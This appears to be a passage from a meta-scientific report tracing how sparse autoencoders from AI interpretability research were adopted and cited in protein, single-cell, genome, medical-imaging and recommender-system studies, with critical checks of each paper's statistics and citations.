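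In one layer of Boltz-2, Migliorini and colleagues found an SAE feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 29.1% of concepts when they counted each amino acid, and for 53.2% when they counted whole complexes. For individual neurons in ESM-2, the figures were 0.8% and 19.7%. Because both the model and the method differ, this comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the SAE.

Features in single-cell models respond to genes, so researchers check whether the genes a feature responds to most strongly belong to the same pathway. If a pathway contains 200 of 10,000 genes, a random set of 20 genes will include 0.4 of them on average. The probability that a random set includes five or more is less than one in 20,000. Because researchers test thousands of pathways this way, they have to correct for the number of tests.

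A gene can be active in the same cells as a feature without causing the feature to activate. To test for this, Claye and colleagues matched a cell that activates the feature with the most similar cells that do not. They replaced the first cell's gene values with those of the matched cells, one gene at a time, and measured how much the feature's activity fell. The genes they found this way affected the features more than those from an ordinary comparison of gene activity.

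An immunologist then interpreted 20 features and 20 neurons from each of two models, without knowing which were which. The features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but nearly half of them remained unexplained by both the immunologist and an automatic pathway search. These features may represent unknown biology or nothing useful, and checking them against a database of known biology cannot show which.

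### InterPLM

Simon and Zou trained SAEs on the layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, which represents each amino acid as 320 numbers, and gave each SAE 10,240 features. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched UniProt concepts, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the model's own neurons per layer matched, covering 15 concepts.

Part of this gap arises because the SAE has 10,240 features and the layer has only 320 neurons, so a search through the features has more chances to find a good match for any concept. The 2,548 matching features are 25% of the SAE's features, while the 46 matching neurons are 14% of the layer, so a given feature is less than twice as likely to match as a given neuron. The difference in concepts covered is still large and supports Simon and Zou's view that ESM-2 stores concepts in superposition. In the journal version, they report that larger ESM-2 models capture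 more concepts and that features can reveal annotations missing from the database.

The case for SAEs is weaker when researchers already know what they want to predict. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) predicted protein functions from the activations of an ESM-2 model. A standard TopK SAE achieved an F-measure of 0.444 (higher is better), compared with 0.537 for an ordinary classifier trained directly on the activations. The paper's own SAE reached 0.579, but it was trained using the function labels. The labels improve its features for known functions, but the main attraction of SAEs is that they don't need labels.

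### The atlas of Geneformer and scGPT

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) is the most detailed single-cell study. It examines whether these models represent which genes control others, or only which genes tend to be active together. Kendiukhov trained a separate TopK SAE on every layer of both models, with 32 features active at a time.

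| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cells used | 2,000 from a leukaemia cell line | 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells |
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Features ever active, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Linked to known biology | 52.4% | 31.0% |

A feature counted as linked to known biology if its top 20 genes matched an entry in at least one of five databases. Features that tended to be active together formed groups with recognisable themes, such as cell division or immune signalling. In Geneformer, the first layer had the highest share of linked features (58.6%), which suggests that much of this knowledge is already present in how the model represents individual genes. The atlas includes no comparison with a model that has random weights. In language-model research, this control raised doubts about automatic scores.

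Kendiukhov also reports that Geneformer packs 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 times. That count combines features from 18 separate layers. Each layer has 4,608 features for 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of four that Kendiukhov chose before training. Another headline figure, that 99.8% of features are invisible to a standard linear method, has a similar weakness because the comparison used only 50 axes per layer. The features point in nearly unrelated directions, so each axis can closely match only one or two of them, and the figure could hardly have been below 98%.

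The test of regulation is more informative. Kendiukhov used data from an experiment that had suppressed genes one at a time, including 48 that encode transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. If Geneformer had learned what a factor controls, suppressing the factor should change features associated with its known target genes. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes tested, but the changes matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 factors (6.2%, 95% Wilson interval 2% to 17%). Kendiukhov had set 30% as a criterion for success.

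Geneformer might have done badly because its SAEs had been trained on only one cell line. Kendiukhov retrained them on a mixture of tissues, and the result rose to 5 of 48, with five factors gained and three lost. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer itself. The retraining makes the choice of cells a less likely explanation but leaves others open. On average, only 2.5 features responded to each suppressed gene, so the test compared about 50 top genes with an incomplete list of targets, and a model that encodes some regulatory information could fail it.

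In a follow-up published in *Bioinformatics* three months later, *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off one feature at a time, recorded which later features changed, and translated these links into pairs of genes. How well the pairs matched known regulation depended on the reference data. They matched the original list of targets only 1.12 times as often as expected, but matched laboratory data on where transcription factors bind to DNA 2.06 times as often as expected. Binding is a loose standard, though, because 37.5% of all possible pairs count as links in those data.

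The links were almost useless for predicting the effects of suppressing a gene. In the leukaemia cells, they gave the right direction of change for 52.08% of gene pairs, compared with 52.06% expected by chance given how often each direction occurs. After a reviewer's comment, Kendiukhov analysed the pairs with direct binding evidence separately and found an advantage over chance of 0.89 percentage points. Kendiukhov treats this as a weak but detectable signal. With 3,545 pairs, however, the standard error is about 0.83 points, so the advantage could easily be chance. The original finding of organised knowledge with little regulatory logic therefore holds up fairly well.

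### Genome models and the competition from simpler methods

Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck (2026), in *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, tested SAEs for removing false reports from software that detects large insertions and deletions in a person's DNA. Of the 50,795 reported variants in the test, 5,953 were false. For the SAE, they used the layer of Evo 2 that Goodfire had studied.

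The unfiltered list had an F1 of 93.8%. Filtering it with a random forest, a standard classifier, using 15 ordinary measurements raised the F1 to 95.7%. Both SAE filters lowered it, to 91.1% for a filter based on SAE features and 92.4% for a neural network trained on those features.

One SAE feature, learned without labels, responded to deletions of Alu elements, short sequences that occur throughout the human genome. Of the deletions that activated it, 98.7% overlapped known Alu elements. Kalra and colleagues suggest using SAEs to find candidate features for simpler classifiers. Language-model researchers similarly recommend SAEs for exploration, not for predicting something already known.

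At ICML 2026, a team led from Northwestern University presented *GENOME-FACTORY* (2026), a software library for genome models that includes SAEs as a standard tool. In its first demonstration, the team trained an SAE with 4,096 hidden units on 2,000 stretches of DNA and found units that tracked the length of each stretch. If each stretch supplied one vector, as the description implies, the SAE had about two hidden units for every training example and could have memorised the data. In a second test, more relevant to biology, a classifier using SAE features recognised binding sites for CTCF, a protein that helps to organise DNA, with 78.8% accuracy. The team describes the tool as an initial step, "rather than a fully validated tool for biological discovery".

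### Who writes the papers

Most authors come from computational biology or from machine-learning groups that work on biological data. Liu and colleagues belong to a software laboratory at Nanjing University. Companies are also well represented, but most are biology companies rather than interpretability companies. Claye works at both Scienta Lab and a French university, and most of the PairSAE team work at Flagship Pioneering, which founds biotechnology companies.

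Goodfire has the clearest personal link to the origin set. Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, who wrote the Conjecture report with one other co-author, later joined the company. No counted paper below lists an AI safety organisation among its author affiliations.

Biologists can use the method without such contacts. Kendiukhov, at the University of Tübingen, wrote both single-cell papers alone and had no external funding for the atlas. The longest run for the follow-up took 7.5 hours on a laptop. The models, the data and the instructions for building an SAE were all public.

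### The biology count

Five papers meet the counting rule, two of them in a journal.

| Paper | First public version | Origin works cited | Earlier biology SAE papers | Older sparse coding | Names AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Preprint, September 2025 | Elhage, Gao | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claye and colleagues | Preprint, October 2025 | Conjecture, Cunningham, Gao | Yes | No | No |
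| Kendiukhov, atlas | Preprint, March 2026 | All six | No | Yes | Yes, in passing |
| Kendiukhov, follow-up | *Bioinformatics*, June 2026 | All six | Only the atlas | Yes | No |
| Murakami and colleagues | *Bioinformatics*, September 2026 | Bricken | Yes | No | No |

All five papers cite the origin set directly, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 57% to 100%. Two of the papers have the same author, and counting them as one widens the interval to 51%–100%. Direct citation is therefore probably common in biology, but the sample cannot show whether it is more common than in vision.

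The count leaves out *InterPLM*, the other early protein papers and *PairSAE* because complete reference lists were not available for them. *PairSAE* is known to cite every origin work except the Conjecture report.

The atlas has the most unusual citation pattern, with all six origin works and two older works on sparse coding but no earlier SAE paper from biology. Kendiukhov describes it as the first systematic application of SAEs to single-cell foundation models, although Claye and colleagues had applied them to scGPT five months earlier. Biologists evidently took up the method more than once, and at least one learned it directly from the safety literature.

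Some of these citations are inaccurate, as are some in language-model research. In the atlas, Kendiukhov credits Gao and colleagues with "scaling to billions of features", but their largest SAE had 16 million. Liu and colleagues credit Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet to Paulo and colleagues, who wrote a paper on describing features automatically.

The "yes" for naming safety is generous, because in the atlas Kendiukhov mentions that SAEs have found "safety-relevant concepts" in language models but gives no safety reason for studying cells. The follow-up cites a review with "AI safety" in its title, which does not count as naming safety. Outside the sample, the impact statement in *GENOME-FACTORY* warns that people could use genome models to design dangerous viruses. This concern is serious but unrelated to why safety researchers developed SAEs.

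### From Anthropic to nanobodies

The chain from Anthropic through *InterPLM* to a later protein paper is a harder test of direct citation, because the later paper could have cited only *InterPLM*, its source for the method, and not Anthropic. Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, studied nanobodies, small antibody fragments that are useful as drugs if they withstand heat. They fine-tuned ESM-2 on 522 nanobodies with known melting temperatures, then trained an SAE on the adapted model's activations for 100,000 other sequences.

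A simple model using only the SAE's features predicted melting temperatures as well as one using the original activations (rank correlations of 0.787 and 0.780, respectively). Some important features responded to amino acids already known to stabilise nanobodies, including one that forms a chemical bridge within the protein. The team also ran physical simulations of nine mutations, and eight agreed with the SAE-based predictions about whether the mutation helped or harmed stability.

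The method passed through these steps:

1. Bricken and colleagues published their SAE design, with its ReLU encoder and sparsity penalty, in October 2023.
2. Simon and Zou applied this type of SAE to ESM-2 in November 2024, citing Anthropic's work, and released their code.
3. Murakami and colleagues state that they used the same architecture as Simon and Zou. They built on the released code with only minor changes, and their SAE has the same 10,240 features.

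The equations in the nanobody paper include the offset that Bricken and colleagues subtract before encoding. Because this step is optional, and Migliorini and colleagues leave it out, its inclusion suggests that the design passed through the chain of papers almost unchanged.

Four of the 48 entries in the nanobody paper's reference list are about SAEs: *Towards Monosemanticity* and the protein papers by Simon et al., Adams et al. and Gujral et al. (The list skips number 20, which has no citation in the text.) Murakami and colleagues write that "a research group at Anthropic" introduced SAEs to language models and that others then applied the method to proteins.

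This account gives one group too much credit, since the Conjecture report and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues both came out before Anthropic's article. So the chain kept the link to AI safety research but reduced its six works to one.

### Obliteration by incorporation

The sociologist Robert K. Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so well known that people stop citing its source. Chemists, for example, rarely cite Mendeleev when they mention the periodic table. Missing citations can therefore be a sign of great influence, which a citation count would underestimate. Merton also described the related "palimpsestic syndrome", in which people credit an idea to whoever they learned it from rather than to its originator.

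All five counted biology papers cite a source for SAEs, and none cites only other biologists. Liu et al., Claye et al. and Murakami et al. all knew of earlier protein SAEs and could have cited only those, but each also cited work from outside biology. These five papers therefore give no sign that safety researchers' work on SAEs is disappearing from citations.

Two papers outside the count come closer. *GENOME-FACTORY* cites no source for the SAE method in the passages that describe and test its SAE. It does cite a 2005 source for each of two very common training losses, so a habit of citing little does not alone explain the omission.

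The other paper, *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026), uses a different method but reviews SAE research on proteins and cells. For the protein SAEs, it cites only work on biological models, including a 2021 paper by Rives and colleagues. That paper is probably the one that introduced an early protein language model, a year before the first work in the origin set. But a short review of biological applications has little need to cite the method's origin, so the omission is weak evidence of palimpsestic crediting.

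Citations of the older sparse-coding literature are declining more noticeably. Claye, Murakami and their colleagues cite nothing on sparse coding from before 2022, and none of the five papers cites the older work in place of the origin set. In this small sample, biologists treat SAEs as a recent import from language-model research. They had seemed likely to cite the older work instead, since sparse methods had been used in genomics since 2006.

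It may also have been too early to test for obliteration. The nanobody paper appeared less than three years after *Towards Monosemanticity*, when authors still had to explain SAEs to biologists, and such explanations usually include a citation. Obliteration would become more likely once reviewers no longer expected one.

These papers already largely omit the original purpose of sparse autoencoders. Murakami and colleagues name Anthropic and explain superposition, but do not mention that the company wanted the method for making AI safer. The researchers wanted to use it to find more stable nanobodies, and they could explain and justify that use without mentioning AI safety.

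## Medical imaging

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024), an October preprint, introduced sparse autoencoders to radiology in a system that writes reports on chest X-rays. Five of the eight authors worked at University College London and two at Microsoft Research. Hugo Fry, who shares first authorship with Ahmed Abdulaal, is listed as an independent researcher. As a MATS participant, Fry had also written the April 2024 web post about an SAE for a vision transformer. This link to AI safety would not appear in a count of affiliations.

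Four of the preprint's authors announced it on LessWrong on 7 October. In the link post, hugofry, Abdulaal and colleagues told interpretability researchers that SAEs can find readable features even in a fairly small set of similar-looking images. According to LessWrong's index of SAE posts, the post received 40 points and one comment, while Fry's April post received 94 points and nine comments. In April, Fry wanted interpretability methods to work on multimodal models so that they could help guard against dangerous general AI. In the X-ray post, the group instead cited rising demand for scans and the errors of existing report-writing systems as motives.

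The preprint's reference list has three LessWrong posts, one post from the AI Alignment Forum and seven entries for articles on Anthropic's website. Part of the team's SAE design comes from Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* of April 2024.

### How the X-ray system writes a report

1. Rad-DINO, a vision transformer for chest X-rays, turns each picture into a class token of 768 numbers.
2. An SAE with 49,152 features, trained on 239,931 X-rays from the public MIMIC-CXR collection, breaks the token into features. On average, 13.6 are active per picture.
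3. For each feature, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the radiologists' reports on the ten pictures that activate it most, and describes what the reports have in common.
4. For a new X-ray, Claude combines the descriptions of the active features into the "findings" section of a report.

The team trained only the SAE, on a single graphics card. They compared the system with CheXagent, a public model for chest X-rays, and with a baseline that copies the report of the most similar training image. They could not run Microsoft's MAIRA models, so they quoted published scores for those.

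| System | Factual agreement with the radiologist's report | Score on 14 common findings | Similarity of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied report | 30.0 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| SAE system | 37.2 | 34.3 | 1.9 |
| MAIRA-1 | 47.8 | 38.6 | 14.2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 | 23.1 |

The low score for wording matters little because nobody trained the system to imitate the radiologists' style. Its lead over CheXagent is large on the 14 findings but negligible on factual agreement. Abdulaal and colleagues also write that the system reaches 92.1% of MAIRA-1's performance and 89.9% of MAIRA-2's on the scores for findings. On the score in the table, where the system beats CheXagent by 52%, the ratios are 89% and 82%.

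A specialist radiologist checked 165 sentences from 30 reports by the SAE system, CheXagent and the baseline. The SAE system's sentences needed 7% fewer edits and had almost half the rate of clinically significant errors. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because they come from one reader and few reports.

The team calls the system "verifiably faithful" to the image model, which seems too strong. Claude names the features from reports without seeing the X-rays, so if patients with pacemakers often have enlarged hearts, it could label a pacemaker feature "enlarged heart". To test the names, the team trained an image generator on Rad-DINO's class tokens and used it to redraw X-rays with a feature added or removed. The pacemaker and enlarged heart examples in the main text changed as expected, but they are only two of more than 49,000 features.

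In July 2025, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied an SAE to MAIRA-2 itself. The team hoped that steering could stop the model from mentioning diseases it recognises unreliably, or from inventing notes about conversations with other doctors. But most of the features were hard to interpret. When the team scored the features' automatic descriptions, 46% fell below 0.5, the level of random guessing, and only 1.8% scored above 0.75.

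### CT and MRI scans

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, a March 2026 preprint, Philipp Wesp and three co-authors at Stanford and in Munich studied 909,873 images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. They trained SAEs on the embeddings of the biomedical model BiomedParse and the general-purpose model DINOv3. They also used a copy of BiomedParse with random weights as a control. Kendiukhov's single-cell atlas had no such control.

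The best SAE for the random model explained 91.5% of the variation in its embeddings, close to the 94.1% for the trained model. But the SAE's features recognised anatomy poorly, with a ROC-AUC of at most 0.65 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The trained models' original embeddings scored about 0.91. An SAE can therefore rebuild embeddings well even when they contain little of medical interest.

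The abstract emphasises that ten features recover up to 87.8% of the original performance. That percentage is a ratio of two ROC-AUC scores, so guessing would score 55%, and the random model's SAEs 67% to 72%. If guessing counts as 0%, ten features recover about 73% for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3, which is still a good result for so few features.

Wesp and colleagues scored how specific each feature is from the organs visible in the ten images that activate it most:

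M = C × (1 − H / log 121)

C measures how much the sets of organs in the ten images overlap, and H is the entropy of the organ counts, which is low if a few organs dominate. The data have labels for 121 organs. A feature whose ten images all show only the same organ scores 1. If all ten images show the same ten organs, C is still 1, but H is log 10 and the score falls to 0.52. The score therefore penalises a feature whose images all show the same slice of the abdomen, because that slice contains many organs.

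DINOv3's features scored higher than BiomedParse's, although DINOv3 had no medical focus. They were also easier to describe. The medical model MedGemma wrote a description for each of the 100 most specific features from each model. A separate run of MedGemma was then given the images for each feature and had to pick the matching description out of five. It picked correctly for 83 DINOv3 features and 70 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected by chance. The other four descriptions were of randomly chosen features, so some of the choices may have been easy, such as telling a knee from a brain.

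The data include only normal anatomy, so the study shows that SAEs can find organs and scan types, but not whether they can find tumours or fractures. No clinician has yet judged the features.

### Tissue slides

SAEs appeared in pathology, the study of diseased tissue, three months before they appeared in radiology. Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) described their July preprint, *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*, as the first investigation of its kind in medical imaging. All of them worked or had worked at PathAI, a company in Boston.

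Later projects were much larger. *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, a 2026 preprint, trained an SAE on more than 120 million patches of tissue from 32 types of cancer. It uses the SAE's features to check which visible structures a clinical model's predictions depend on, and to alter the corresponding concepts inside the model.

Pathology image models can also pick up which hospital prepared a slide, and *EXPOSE* (2026) uses SAEs to look for embeddings that are more robust to such differences. *SCALE* (2026) looks for counterfactual explanations, which describe how a slide would have to differ for a model's prediction to change. Its SAE expands 1,536 numbers per tile into 12,288 features, and still uses the plain ReLU encoder and sparsity penalty of 2023.

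*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) reports that earlier researchers linked SAE features in a pathology model to cell counts but did not find such features in a model trained on ordinary photographs. Wesp and colleagues' results for DINOv3 seem to conflict with this. Perhaps a general model can learn shapes that also distinguish organs, but must be trained on stained tissue to distinguish cells. The benchmark paper also criticises earlier pathology work for studying one model at a time and relying on human review or cell annotations to interpret features.

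### Few papers in medical journals

This work first appeared at machine-learning workshops. PathAI's team presented *Interpretability Analysis on a Pathology Foundation Model Reveals Biologically Relevant Embeddings* at an ICML 2024 workshop and *Learning Biologically Relevant Features in a Pathology Foundation Model Using Sparse Autoencoders* at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop. NeurIPS 2025 lists a more cautiously titled follow-up, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*. The last two abstracts begin with almost the same sentences, so counting each title as a separate adoption of the method would count one developing project several times. The MAIRA-2 study appeared at an ICML 2025 workshop.

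In a 2026 pathology paper, Tamura, Zhang and colleagues, from a medical school in Hiroshima and a medical research institute in Tokyo, used whole-slide labels to select useful SAE features. The paper appeared at the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing, a computational biology conference, so an index could easily classify it as biology.

None of the imaging studies described here appeared in a clinical journal, though there are too few of them to show that radiology journals or MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing, have published nothing on SAEs. But a medical journal article from May 2026 still cites the X-ray paper as a preprint, 19 months after its release, along with a 2025 paper on mammograms.

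### Two meanings of safety

In medicine, safety usually means that a treatment or device does not harm the patient. In the origin set, the concern was more with AI systems that deceive people or pursue their own goals. Both concerns are reasons to look inside a model, so papers about them can sound alike.

The abstract of the MAIRA-2 study opens with the claim that interpretability can improve the "safety, transparency and trust" of AI models. "Safety" is better read here as patient safety, because the sentence adds that this matters especially in healthcare, where decisions have serious consequences. Grammatically, though, the word refers to the safety of AI. Under the counting rule, the phrase alone would not qualify as a "yes" for naming AI safety.

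Other words can also mislead a keyword search. Wesp and colleagues use "fundamental misalignment" to mean that a model's internal numbers do not correspond to the concepts doctors use, but a keyword search would take this for a reference to AI alignment. In pathology, *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* connects safe clinical use with predictions that depend on the tissue rather than on folds in it or how a laboratory prepared the slide.

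The two kinds of safety overlap in practice. A hospital that stops MAIRA-2 from reporting a phone call to a colleague when none took place is preventing a false statement by an AI system, which safety researchers also study. The hospital is concerned that a doctor might act on the false report, and it would be just as concerned if a human had written it.

### A review for medical readers

*Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, May 2026), the journal article mentioned above, introduced the method to doctors. Its five authors work at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and in neurosurgery at Brown University. The article is not included in the imaging count because it is a review of language models in medicine.

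The paper presents the SAE as a type of ordinary autoencoder, citing a 2006 paper by Hinton and Salakhutdinov, and then explains superposition with the example of "heart failure" spread over many neurons. For SAEs on language models, it relies mainly on Cunningham and colleagues and on Gao and colleagues. It cites neither *Toy Models of Superposition* nor either of Anthropic's two SAE articles, although it names Anthropic's Claude as a model that researchers have begun to map. The nanobody paper from biology gave Anthropic all the credit for bringing SAEs to language models, while this paper gives it none, so which safety researchers a paper credits may depend largely on which articles its authors happened to read.

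Some of the review's references do not match the sentences that cite them. The reference for mapping GPT and Claude is a clinical trial of how a language model influences doctors' diagnoses. A remark about avoiding time-consuming chart reviews cites Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper on the visual cortex. These are probably numbering errors, but a citation database would record the second as an ordinary citation of sparse coding work.

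Metzger and colleagues advise doctors to treat SAEs as "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools". If a model diagnoses heart failure while features for fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart are active, a doctor learns what information the model represented, but not whether the diagnosis is right. They also warn that doctors may disagree on a feature's name. One might label a feature for chest pain and raised troponin (a sign of heart damage) "myocardial infarction", while another might label it "unstable angina".

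Their account of the practical obstacles is less reliable. They write that hospitals must hire physicians to label features, but the X-ray team and Wesp's group used language models, with the weaknesses described above. They put the cost of training one SAE at $1,000 to $4,000, but they assume 500 to 3,000 hours (a figure for large language models) at $2 to $4 an hour, which comes to $1,000 to $12,000.

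AI safety is not among the review's stated motives. Its closest proposal is to use SAEs to "guardrail agentic decision-making", which here means making a model follow clinical guidelines, or an individual doctor's preferences, when it recommends treatment.

### The medical imaging count

Only two papers enter the count, and both date from 2024, so the sample is smaller and older than intended.

| Entry | Le and colleagues | Abdulaal and colleagues |
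|---|---|---|
| First public version | Preprint, July 2024 | Preprint, October 2024 |
| Origin works cited | Four of the six | Elhage, Cunningham, Bricken, Templeton |
| Names AI safety | No | Not in the main text |

Both papers cite the origin set directly, but with only two papers the Wilson interval is 34% to 100%, the same as in vision and too wide to be of much use. The entry for Le and colleagues is based on the reference list in their December 2024 revision, which may include works that the July version did not. Abdulaal and colleagues also cite Le's pathology paper, which is an intermediary, and a 1993 paper on matching pursuit, a classical sparse-coding algorithm.

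Several later papers fall outside the count, as some did in vision, but also cite the origin set:

- Wesp and colleagues cite Elhage, Cunningham and Bricken.
- *EXPOSE* cites Cunningham and Gao.
- *SCALE* cites Cunningham.
- *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026), on grading prostate cancer, cites Templeton.
- *PSF-Med* (2026) cites Cunningham and Bricken.

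These papers show that direct citation continued until at least November 2026, even though pathologists had papers of their own to cite by then. They cannot show how common it is. *EXPOSE* cites PathAI's follow-up study, and the Gleason paper cites *EXPOSE*, but each also cites an origin work. Obliteration by incorporation has therefore not happened in this chain, and the biology papers gave no evidence of it either.

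*PSF-Med* investigates why a medical model sometimes changes its answer when a user rewords a question about an image. It borrows both the idea of using SAEs and a trained SAE from the safety laboratories, applying one from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection to MedGemma. This avoided the need to train a new SAE, but the borrowed one may lack features that MedGemma acquired from medical data, because DeepMind trained it on the general-purpose model.

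The X-ray paper's reference list contains errors that can mislead automatic counts. It lists *Toy Models of Superposition* as "A mathematical framework for transformer circuits: Toy model". *Scaling Monosemanticity* appears twice, once under Neel Nanda's name and once under "Sonnet Templeton", which apparently combines the name of the lead author, Adly Templeton, with that of the model in the title, Claude 3 Sonnet. Only the web addresses identify the intended works.

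## Recommender systems

A recommender system predicts what people will want next from what they and others have clicked, watched or bought. In one simple design, training gives every item a vector of length 1, and items that attract the same people get vectors that point in similar directions. The system adds up the vectors of everything in a user's history and scores each new item by the dot product of its vector with that sum. If someone has watched two horror films with vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the user's vector is (1.8, 0.6). A third horror film at (0.96, 0.28) then scores 1.90, while a musical at (0, 1) scores 0.6. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) studied ELSA, a recommender of this kind, with 512 to 2,048 numbers per item. Sequential recommenders instead process the history in order, much as a language model processes tokens, and produce a vector for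 predicting the next item.

People can rarely interpret the individual numbers in these vectors. An SAE trained on the vectors yields features that researchers can compare with genres, actors or brands, even if the recommender's training data contained only user and item IDs.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) appear to have been the first to use SAEs to interpret recommenders, in *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They posted their preprint in November, the same month as a paper on SAEs for text retrieval. Spišák and colleagues knew of no other work that used SAEs to interpret recommenders.

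The field's vocabulary makes it easy to misdate the arrival of sparse autoencoders in recommender systems. The title of a well-known 2019 recommender called EASE is *Embarrassingly shallow autoencoders for sparse data*, but "sparse" there describes the data, since most users have tried only a few of the items. Wang and colleagues list EASE and a 2011 method, SLIM, as earlier uses of "SAE-based structures". Counting SLIM as a sparse autoencoder would date the method's arrival 13 years too early.

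Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University trained SAEs on the 64-dimensional user vectors of several recommenders. Each SAE had 1,024 features, with eight active at a time. A language model described each feature from five examples, and the team scored the description by how well it predicted the feature's activity on other examples. Some features represented gluten-free baking mixes, K-pop and the Star Trek films.

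On Amazon grocery data, 157 descriptions of SAE features for the sequential recommender SASRec scored at least 0.8, compared with ten descriptions of SASRec's own dimensions. But the SAE had 16 times as many features as SASRec had dimensions, and about 16% of descriptions reached 0.8 in both cases. The SAE did better on Yelp restaurant data, where 17% of its feature descriptions reached 0.8, compared with 2% for SASRec's dimensions. Three experts rated a sample of descriptions 3.89 out of 4 for relevance on average, but they saw only descriptions that had scored above 0.8.

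### Reading and steering

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) tested more thoroughly whether features match known properties of items. The team, at Sber AI Lab in Moscow, trained two small transformers on film ratings and one of them on music as well. They used 60% of the training users for the recommender and the other 40% for the SAE, which had 2,048 features. They then looked for the feature whose activity correlated most strongly with each genre.

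In the transformer GPTRec, the best SAE features for 19 film genres had an average correlation of 0.44 with their genres, while the best neurons averaged 0.20. Horror had the clearest feature (0.71) and crime the weakest (0.29). Searching 2,048 features gives an advantage over searching 64 neurons, but this probably explains only part of the gap, because the average stayed about the same for all SAE sizes above 256 features. Some features matched categories missing from the genre labels, such as Japanese anime and films from the 1980s.

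However, these SAEs were not very sparse. On average, 102 features were active at once, more than the 64 numbers in the vector they described. A single feature may still be readable, but a user's whole vector can't be reduced to a short list of features.

The team steered the recommender by setting one feature to a chosen value, rebuilding the activations and running the rest of the model on them. One user's recommendations were mostly action films and thrillers. Raising the science fiction feature to 5 filled the list with science fiction, much of it still action or thriller. Across all users, values between −2 and 2 usually reduced ranking accuracy by less than 10%, while values beyond 5 could reduce it much more.

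The team also steered with an ordinary classifier trained on genre labels. It worked about as well as the SAE for science fiction, action and fantasy, better for children's films and worse for westerns. A film service that already has genre labels therefore gains little from using an SAE for steering by genre. In the second transformer, BERT4Rec, steering with the SAE feature that best matched westerns mainly increased the number of war films, with no obvious warning that it would.

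Spišák and colleagues worked on recommenders that ignore the order of a user's history. They trained 288 SAEs, covering two recommenders, two datasets and a range of sizes and settings, and placed each SAE between the recommender's encoder and decoder. To steer, they scaled a user's feature values to add up to 1, giving z, and mixed in the chosen feature:

z′ = (1 − α)z + αeⱼ

Here eⱼ is a list with 1 for feature j and 0 everywhere else, and α sets the strength. With α at 0.15, turning up a feature linked to the tag "love story" led the system to recommend *Casablanca* as well as *Titanic* to a fan of classic Hollywood films.

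ELSA kept 95% of its original recall when 32 features described each user. Training the SAE to preserve the vector's direction rather than its exact values raised this to 97%. The other recommender, MultVAE, lost more accuracy and was harder to steer. One method of matching tags to features failed completely because it assigned the same features to many tags.

Spišák and colleagues call Wang and colleagues' conclusions "over-optimistic". They describe the earlier work as a test of SASRec alone, but the January 2026 revision of that work covers four recommenders. The revised results still support their criticism. Replacing SASRec's user vectors with the SAE's reconstructions reduced its ranking score on music data from 0.158 to 0.121, a loss of 24%, although Wang and colleagues describe performance as largely stable.

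Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, used a steering method called PopSteer to fix recommenders' tendency to favour items that are already popular.

1. Invent users who choose only popular items and others who choose only unpopular ones.
2. Run both groups through the recommender and the SAE, and measure how differently each feature responds to them. The measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by a pooled standard deviation.
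3. For real users, turn down the features that respond to popular items and turn up those that respond to unpopular ones, with larger changes for larger values of d.

On a set of film ratings, adjusting all 4,096 features raised the share of recommendations that went to unpopular films from 49% to 62%, while ranking accuracy fell by 5%. Random noise that reduced accuracy by a similar amount raised the share to only 55%.

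Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, added a stricter comparison by making the same adjustments to randomly chosen features. PopSteer did clearly better than this baseline on the film and beer datasets. On the restaurant dataset, the difference was small, and the random features did slightly better under the strictest feature selection. There is therefore good evidence that the method finds the right features on two of the three datasets.

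### Compression

SAEs can reduce the storage that large recommender systems need, a use unrelated to interpretability. A service with 100 million items needs a vector for each and must search them quickly for candidates to show a user. With an SAE, it needs to store only the active features of each vector.

In *The Future is Sparse*, Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues (2025) tested an SAE called CompresSAE for compressing item vectors at Recombee, a Prague company that provides recommendations to other businesses. They started with 768-number vectors from Nomic, a text-embedding model. CompresSAE expanded each vector to 4,096 features and kept 32. Each kept feature needs four bytes for its value and four for its position, so an item takes 256 bytes instead of 3,072, a twelfth of the space. Training took about 100 seconds on one graphics card.

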